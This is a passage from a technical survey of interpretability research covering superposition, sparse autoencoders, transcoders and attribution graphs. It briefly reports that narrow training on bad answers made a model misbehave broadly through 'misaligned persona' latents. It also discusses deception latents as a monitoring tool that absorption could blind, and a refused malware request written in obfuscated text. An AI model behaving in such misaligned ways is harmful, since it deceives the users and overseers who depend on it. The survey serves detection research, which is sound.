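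Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. Braun and colleagues had placed the 100 inputs along random directions in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. Such directions overlap slightly, with typical dot products of about 0.03, so the stream carried a little of every input into the output for every other. The neurons had to correct this as well as compute the ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task was equivalent to training the neurons alone on

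$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ describes the unintended mixing.

When Shi and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat an error of 0.083 on sparse inputs. A network already trained with mixing went straight back to that error when they continued its training without it. When they used random matrices for $M$, the advantage grew with the size of the entries up to about 0.03, then shrank. These results are good evidence that the advantage came from the mixing, though they couldn't fully explain how. Weights they derived from $M$ alone also beat 0.083, but not by as much as the trained network. They add that the curves come from single training runs.

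The original network is therefore a poor example of computation in superposition, but a small change to the training produced a better one. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual stream, and with it the mixing. When they trained the network on squared error, it again learned only half the ReLUs. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well. Heimersheim co-authored all three papers.

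The power to which the loss raises each error can change which solution is better. Suppose a network can either get one output exactly right and the other wrong by 1, or get both wrong by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so getting one output exactly right is better. The fourth powers of the errors add up to 1 and about 0.82, so spreading the error across both outputs is better.

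Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network does it. Each input activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 such sets. The output weights detect which set is active. When they moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the strongest output was the second input's in every case they tried. They could rebuild the network from a list of the sets and three numbers. The rebuilt network's error was 1.13 times the original's, whereas ignoring half the inputs gave 28 times the original's error. The outputs are all somewhat too small, as in the pentagon, because shrinking them reduces interference.

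This is convincing evidence that a trained network can compute in superposition, but whether it does depends heavily on the loss. Developers train language models mainly with a third loss, based on the probability assigned to the next token, so we can't tell from this experiment which solution to expect from those models.

### What is known about language models

The evidence that features share dimensions is clearest at the output. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 768 dimensions in its residual stream, so if we count each token as a feature, the features' directions have to overlap. Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, used a toy model to predict that when features share dimensions, prediction error should fall in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. In open language models they found that it fell as $1/m^{0.91}$,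 which is close. But they measured overlap only in the output layer, and the match doesn't show that interference causes the error.

The compound-word neurons described earlier are still the best direct evidence of superposition in the middle layers. Barez and colleagues wrote in late 2026 that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

Interference causes small errors, which would build up if each layer computed with the slightly wrong outputs of the last. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* therefore adds layers that reduce these errors. There is some evidence of a similar mechanism in large language models. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim disturbed the models' activations and found signs of error correction for specific features.

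The neat shapes probably don't carry over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to have superposition, and a mixture of neurons with one meaning and neurons with several, but they were much less sure about the geometry. Their pentagons depend on features that are independent and equally important, and features of real text are neither. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained a toy network on data about which words occur together in internet text. Related words formed clusters, and some formed circles, as researchers have also seen in language models. Much of the interference was helpful, as it was for neighbouring features in the pentagon. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) found overlaps in trained language models that reflected relations in meaning, using a fairly small set of features that had human ratings.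 A real model may therefore use the overlap between two features, and a method that treats all overlap as noise could remove it.

Elhage and colleagues also predicted from the toy models that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, because they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

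## Splitting activations into sparse features

To separate features in superposition, a researcher needs a list of more directions than the layer has dimensions, and a way to tell which few are active on each input. Finding such a list is called dictionary learning, which Barez and colleagues trace back to work on sparse coding from the 1990s. For language models, researchers mostly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An SAE learns without labelled examples, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Researchers originally hoped that each of its learned elements, or latents, would match one feature of the language model.

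### Encoder, decoder and loss

The researcher runs the model on a large amount of text and records the activation vector $x$ at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. The encoder turns $x$ into a longer list of latent activations $z$, and the decoder turns these into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

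Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of latent $i$. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

$$L = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most of the latent activations to zero.

Suppose $x$ is (3, 4), the biases are zero, and three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). We can write $x$ as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of $7\lambda$, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of $5\lambda$. Both reconstructions are exact, so the one that uses only the third direction has the lower loss.

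The encoder has to compute the better answer with one dot product and one ReLU per latent. If it used the decoder directions as its weights, the dot products would be 3, 4 and 5, so all three latents would be active and the reconstruction would be (6, 8), twice the input. Training therefore has to produce encoder weights and biases that keep the first two latents off for this input.

The penalty also makes activations too small. With only the third latent active and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(5 - z)^2 + z$, which is lowest at $z = 4.5$ instead of 5. A second problem is that halving every activation and doubling every decoder direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

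In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. In our example with $k = 1$, only the 5 remains, and the reconstruction is exactly (3, 4). Removing the penalty stops the shrinkage, and choosing $k$ lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly. In their tests, TopK also reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version at the same sparsity.

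Two later variants are common. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold.

### Labelling the latents

Training does not label the latents it produces, so researchers have to describe them afterward. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure for this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They collected up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated a latent and asked GPT-4o-mini for a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then read the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the latent, and guessed whether each passage did. The latent's interpretability score is the share of correct guesses, and random guessing would score about 50%.

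A label can score well on this test and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word 'stop'" fits every passage that activates this latent. It also correctly excludes nearly all randomly chosen passages that don't activate it, because few of them contain "stop". Adding near misses, such as "stop sign", would expose the mistake.

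Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well the text that activated a latent matched its label. These ratings test whether the concept is present when the latent is active, but not whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. SAEs turned out to be weak at the latter.

### From a 512-neuron layer to GPT-4

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. They found latents for features such as DNA sequences, Arabic script and legal language. Nobody knew then whether the method would work on a large model.

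Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, answered this eight months later by training three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Changing the latents' values also changed the model's output in ways that matched their labels. Some latents concerned deception, sycophancy or security flaws in code, but Templeton and colleagues warned that a model can have latents for deception without deceiving anyone.

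Many latents in these dictionaries were dead, meaning they didn't activate once in 10 million tokens. The share was 2% in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million live latents out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, saw up to 90% die when they took no countermeasures. They reduced the share by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining error. In their largest SAE, with 16 million latents trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, only 7% were dead.

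They then replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstructions. GPT-4's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Prediction error falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate increase in error corresponds to a large loss of compute. The 10% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of GPT-4's features that the SAE captured.

The same SAE scores 98.2% on the share-explained measure described earlier. But that measure's baseline is the model with these activations set to zero, which ruins its predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. The compute figure is more informative, and it is sobering for a single layer. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* suggests that fully mapping a leading model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

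### Choosing the size and the sparsity

No theory gives the right number of latents for a real model. Templeton and colleagues measured how the training loss depended on the number of latents and training steps, then chose the best combination for the compute they had. They also found that capturing rarer concepts required more latents. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

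Reconstruction can't be the only measure of a dictionary's quality, though. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with a latent for every possible direction would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active latent but explain nothing.

The number of latents active per token involves a trade-off between missed detections and false ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) searched hundreds of SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for the model Gemma 2 2B for latents that detect a word's first letter. When few latents were active per token, the letter latents tended to be right when active but missed many words. As the number rose, they tended to miss fewer words but were more often active by mistake. The best balance was around 25–50 active latents in the first half of the layers and 50–100 in the second, although it varied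 from letter to letter. It makes sense to compare SAEs of several sizes and sparsities on a concept for which we have labels.

### Splitting and absorption

A concept that has one latent in a small dictionary may have several in a larger one. For example, "mathematics" may split into "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". Splitting shows up when a probe using two latents detects the concept much better than a probe using only the best one. It usually does little harm, because both latents are easy to find and the finer distinction may be useful.

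Absorption is worse. Every "short" starts with S, so an SAE with a latent for each of these features should activate both on that word. But the SAE can save an activation by building the S direction into the "short" latent and leaving the general S latent off. Suppose a text has 1,000 words that start with S, and 50 of them are "short":

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
| --- | --- | --- |
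| Active on "sun" | S latent | S latent |
| Active on "short" | S latent and "short" latent | "short" latent only |
| Direction of the "short" latent | "short" | "short" plus S |
| Total activations of the two latents | 950 + 2 × 50 = 1,050 | 950 + 50 = 1,000 |

The reconstruction is the same in both cases, but absorption also lowers the L1 penalty (the $\lambda$ term above). If both features have strength 1 and lie at right angles, two separate latents have activations that sum to 2 on the word "short", while one latent along the diagonal has an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Absorption therefore lowers the loss, so it can arise even when training works properly.

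Chanin and colleagues reproduced feature absorption with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, without superposition. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first feature's latent stopped responding to inputs that contained both.

In Gemma 2 2B, they found an S latent that looked reliable but was inactive on "short", where a latent for the word itself was active instead. The "short" latent's direction overlapped with the S direction only about a fifth as much as the S latent's did, but it was about five times as active as the S latent is when active, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they first took out the latent's component along the S direction, removing the rest of it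 had no significant effect.

To search for more cases, they trained an ordinary probe for each letter and collected the words the probe classified correctly but the SAE's letter latents missed. They counted a case as absorption if a single other latent, overlapping with the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and more often in larger and sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher, because the test misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction.

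This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to warn of behavior such as deception. A "deception" latent could fail to activate on exactly the kinds of deception that have their own latents, and a researcher could not tell this from the passages that activate it most strongly. The researcher has to look for examples of deception that do not activate the latent.

### Different runs and sizes give different dictionaries

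Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features when started from different random weights. A researcher can check for this by training two SAEs that differ only in the random seed and finding the closest match in the second dictionary for each latent in the first. A latent without a match may still be useful, but it's hard to argue that it is one of the network's own units. Korznikov and colleagues note that the theory of dictionary learning gives reason to expect such mismatches, since finding the best dictionary can be computationally intractable, and under weak conditions the data don't determine a unique one.

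The units also depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose a network represents objects in 10 colours and 10 shapes, as a colour direction plus a shape direction. A dictionary of 20 latents can have one latent for each colour and one for each shape, with two active per object. A dictionary of 100 can have a latent for every combination, such as "red square", with one active per object. The larger dictionary is sparser and equally accurate, but it doesn't show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

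Real dictionaries seem to behave this way. Chanin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask and colleagues (2025) concluded that SAEs don't find canonical units of analysis, because small dictionaries miss features and the latents of large ones can be divided further. Researchers therefore have to choose a level of detail that suits their question.

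### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's errors would matter less if they were random noise. To test whether they are, we can compare the effect of replacing the true activation with the SAE's reconstruction to the effect of moving the true activation the same distance in a random direction. If the errors were like random noise, both changes should affect the model's predictions about equally.

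Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) changed a model's output probabilities 2 to 4.5 times as much as random error of the same size, measured by KL divergence. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, found a ratio of about 3 in a 3-billion-parameter model, even though the SAE explained 86.4% of the variance. So the part of the activations that the SAE misses contains information that later layers use. Some of the gap may also arise because later layers ignore most random directions.

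Claflin trained an extra network to predict the SAE's error from its latents, including products of pairs of latents, and the ratio fell to 2.1. He takes this as evidence that the layer also encodes how features combine. But the linear part of the extra network produced almost all of the improvement, and he acknowledges that a much larger SAE might learn some of what the extra network captured.

Adding more latents may not remove the error completely. Gao and colleagues found that a curve fitted their measurements better when it included an error that would remain however large the dictionary became. They suggest that activations may contain noise or other kinds of structure that a sparse sum of directions describes badly.

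### DeepMind's comparison with probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results from a practical test of whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data. The SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes on the raw activations, although a classifier that relies on a few meaningful latents might be expected to generalise better. The probes also need much less compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

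*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Simple methods without SAEs did about as well at spotting misleading correlations and low-quality datasets, two uses for which SAEs had seemed promising. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, reports that probes on SAE latents didn't consistently beat the alternatives even under difficult conditions. It also says that an SAE with better reconstruction may not be more useful.

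Sam Marks, who had worked on the truth directions described earlier, disagreed with the conclusions people drew from such tests. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiments mainly test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. If a method that uses no interpretability performs best, that is evidence against interpretability in general for the task, not against SAEs in particular.

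A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the latents contain only part of the information in the activations, so a probe on the activations starts with an advantage. The model may also have its own concept that nearly matches the human label "harmful intent". An SAE that found the model's concept would describe the model better but do worse on the human labels.

The DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the SAEs failed to find the right concept. They also had reasons beyond this one experiment for changing course. Other practical attempts had failed, researchers had found absorption and missing features, and the few successes seemed contrived.

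These results further support using probes when we already have labels, but they are weak evidence about whether latents match the model's own concepts.

### Dictionaries that stay close to random

Korznikov and colleagues examined the second issue more directly. They first used artificial activations, whose true features they knew. Each activation was a 100-dimensional sum of about 20 active features out of 3,200, and they gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three 7–9%, almost all of them the most common features.

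This is a harsh test. If features have random directions and similar strengths, the interference in a simple reading of one feature is about $\sqrt{k/m}$ times that feature's strength, where $k$ is the number of active features and $m$ the number of dimensions. For 20 active features in 100 dimensions, that is 0.45. For 160 in 2,304, as in one of the paper's experiments on a real model, it would be only 0.26. The exact recovery rates therefore don't carry over to real models, but the test shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions.

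For real activations, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they restricted what training could change. In one they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another the encoder directions. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. Here are results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B:

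| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single latent as a probe | Causal editing score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score tests whether swapping some of the latents for "Paris" with those for another city, such as Tokyo, changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while leaving its answer for the language spoken there as French. On the automatic labelling test described earlier, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

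One reason is the large number of latents. Among 73,728 random directions, a few are bound to align roughly with any given concept, so the best single latent can work fairly well as a probe by chance. Good labels and successful edits are therefore weak evidence that training found the network's features.

But the abstract's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, because no single baseline comes close on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

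The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. These latents can therefore learn a good deal about a feature without aligning with it exactly. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the cosine with such a feature to 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing accuracy to 0.64.

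They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the three restricted versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure. This takes little work compared with the work that could be wasted by building on a dictionary that is little better than a random one.

### Uses that have held up

Researchers on both sides of the DeepMind dispute now treat SAEs much like a clustering method, which sorts data into groups that may or may not be the true ones. They can still suggest hypotheses, as Nanda's team found. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used SAEs to study why training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it misbehave on unrelated topics. They found latents for "misaligned personas", which suggested a possible cause. To test it, they strengthened or weakened one of these latents,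 and this changed how much the model misbehaved.

Sparse features can also help remove a misleading cue that nobody has labelled in the data. Marks and colleagues took a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They read descriptions of the latents it used and removed those about gender, without any data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, so Marks accepts that the task was easier than it looked. He still expects the approach to help where no such simple fix exists. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting the missing data.

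Shi and colleagues likewise conclude in their 2026 survey that recovered features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings.

An SAE also describes activations at only one point in the model. It can show that a layer represents the Golden Gate Bridge, but not which earlier features produced that representation or how later layers use it. Researchers have therefore turned to transcoders, which use sparse latents to approximate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

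## Tracing how features produce one another

Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a latent for "Dallas" in an early layer and one for "Texas" in a later layer, and both are active on the same prompt. We can't determine from their directions alone whether the first helped produce the second, because the MLPs in between apply nonlinear functions to whatever mixture of latents reaches them.

Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the strengths of two latents. Raising $A$ from 0 to 1 has no effect if $B$ is 0, but raises the neuron's activation by 1 if $B$ is 1, so no single number describes the connection from $A$ to this neuron. A typical latent also combines the outputs of many neurons.

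One way around this is to measure the effects on particular inputs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits out of SAE latents instead of heads or neurons, keeping the latents that had a causal effect on the behaviour. They applied the method to the profession classifier described earlier, and also used it to find thousands of circuits automatically, for behaviours that no researcher had picked out. This work was the forerunner of the method below, but it did not show the computation inside the MLPs.

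### Transcoders

A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like those of an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input:

$$L = \|\mathrm{TC}(x) - \mathrm{MLP}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

In the example above, it could learn one latent for "$A$ and $B$ together", which reads both with fixed weights and stays off unless both are present. The nonlinearity is now inside a latent, and the route through the residual stream from one latent to the next is linear. If latent $i$ has activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and a later latent $j$ has encoder direction $e_j$, then $i$ adds

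$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of $j$. With an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.5, the contribution is 1.5. Only the activation changes from prompt to prompt.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed this way of tracing circuits. They trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the transcoders were at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

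### Letting one latent write to many layers

Models often repeat the same information in layer after layer. This may be because the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, so normalisation shrinks older information unless later layers amplify it. If every layer has its own transcoder, each repetition appears as a separate latent. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents.

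Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

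Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream that the latents at layer $\ell$ read, $a^{\ell}$ contains their activations, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ approximates the output of that layer's MLP. Each latent has one encoder direction but a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. The Copenhagen chain collapsed into latents at layer 1. For an analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

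The shorter graph can also be wrong about the mechanism. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two concepts then reinforced each other through the layers. The CLT graph can't show this reinforcement, even if it occurs in the original model.

CLTs also take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic estimated that training one with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 chip, and one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B about 3,840 hours. Their largest CLT, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million latents.

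### Building an attribution graph

The researcher first builds a replacement model by substituting the CLT's approximation for each MLP. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded the easiest cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The result is good for a model with no original MLPs left, but the match rate is too low for the replacement model to be relied on to explain any particular answer.

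They therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run, and at each layer and position they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's approximation. These corrections guarantee that the local model's output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

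An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the likely output tokens and the corrections, which appear as error nodes. An error node feeds other nodes but has no inputs of its own, so tracing stops there. The weight of the edge from node $s$ to node $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear route from its decoder directions to the encoder direction of $t$. Some routes run straight along the residual stream. Others pass through attention heads, weighted by the frozen attention patterns. Because everything between latents is linear, the edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold.

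In an invented graph with one latent, the latent receives 3 from an input token and 1 from an error node. The latent adds 4 to the output token's score, and a second error node adds 1. The latent therefore supplies 80% of that score, and the input token supplies 75% of the latent's input. The input token accounts for 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the influence on the output, and the error nodes account for the other 40%.

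For a whole graph, the researcher takes the absolute values of the edges and scales them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

The 60% in our example is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the error-free share of each node's direct inputs, weighted by the node's influence, which here gives (0.80 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.80)/1.80 = 78%. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", a CLT scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78.

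Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researcher prunes the graph. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. On one prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a setting that pruned less left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

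The researcher then groups latents that play the same role. In "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so the three form one group, called a "supernode". Ameisen and colleagues grouped latents by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping. As a control, it compares the effect of changing a group with the effect of changing the same number of random latents at each layer, chosen from outside the groups.

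The last step is to test the graph in the original model. The researcher multiplies a group's activations by a factor, often negative, calculates the resulting MLP outputs over a range of layers, holds those outputs fixed, and lets the later layers run normally. Attention patterns stay frozen here too.

If the graph has an edge from latent A to latent B, suppressing A in this test lowers B almost automatically, because the experiment adds up the same linear effects as the graph. The test therefore mainly checks the next step, from B to latent C or to the output, where the graph's prediction can fail. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent.

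### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might work out "Texas" first, or it might have learned that "Austin" tends to follow "Dallas" and "capital".

The graph contained a two-step route and a parallel shortcut. In the two-step route, "Dallas" latents activated "Texas" latents, and "capital" latents activated a "say a capital" group. The "Texas" latents and the "say a capital" group both promoted "say Austin".

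Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" latents weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely intact. Without "say a capital", the model's answers were no longer capitals.

To swap the hidden step, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which latents represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer. But the earlier objection about "France" and "Paris" still applies, since the California latents may promote "Sacramento" directly as well as through a general step for finding capitals.

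The swaps also needed large changes in activation. In the online discussion *SAE vs. RepE*, a commenter who otherwise praised the paper noted that the swap from Texas to China set the China latents to 8 times their original activation and the Texas latents to −2 times theirs. Removing Texas should only require setting its latents to 0. If the Texas latents originally add 3 points to the score of "Austin", setting them to 0 removes those points, but setting them to −2 times their original activation subtracts 6 points, which also pushes the model away from "Austin". The commenter took the large factors as a sign that the latents hadn't cleanly separated the concepts.

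Ameisen and colleagues chose the strengths by trial and error. They suspect that such experiments capture only part of each mechanism, so the latents have to be changed more strongly to make up for the rest. Lindsey and colleagues add that swaps to places other than US states needed the largest injections, perhaps because the latents for those places fit the circuit less naturally. The swaps are good evidence that these latents can control the answer through a step like "which state", but much weaker evidence about how far the model relies on those latents at their normal strength.

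### Latents that serve several tasks

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of latents estimates the sum at about 92, while another computes its last digit, 5. Combining these results gives 95. The last digit depends on a "lookup table" latent that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

The model needs such an intermediate step because no latent can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A latent's input is the sum of a separate contribution from each number, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If a latent is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must therefore also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, which don't equal 5.

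Reversing the sign of the latents for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, which is still about the right size and ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the latents for "ends in 9" gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

The same lookup latent is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as tables of astronomical observations and academic citations. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995 because the volumes count up from 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the latent for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is the change we would expect from the latent's role in arithmetic, which is good evidence that the two tasks share an operation.

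Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 latents in the groups that seemed to work across languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. Replacing the "antonym" latents with "synonym" latents from an English prompt produced a suitable synonym in each language. They used 6 times the normal activation, but the change took effect at about 4 times the normal level in each language.

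Addition is unusual because the researchers could check each latent on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had mistaken the lookup latent for one that represents "the sum ends in 5" when they relied on ordinary text examples. Labels for latents about refusal or deception are probably less reliable, because there is no similarly complete set of inputs to check them on.

### What the graphs leave out

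Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these examples capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. When the method works, a trained researcher can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, though validation can take longer.

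One cause of failure is reconstruction error. The largest CLT for the research model had a normalised error of 11.5%, and the one for Haiku had an error of 21.7%. The error also varies between prompts. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capitals and misspelled words, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

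Another limitation is that the method freezes attention. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't explain why the head attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues call this a kind of regression because older methods could explain it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the label "(B)" but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

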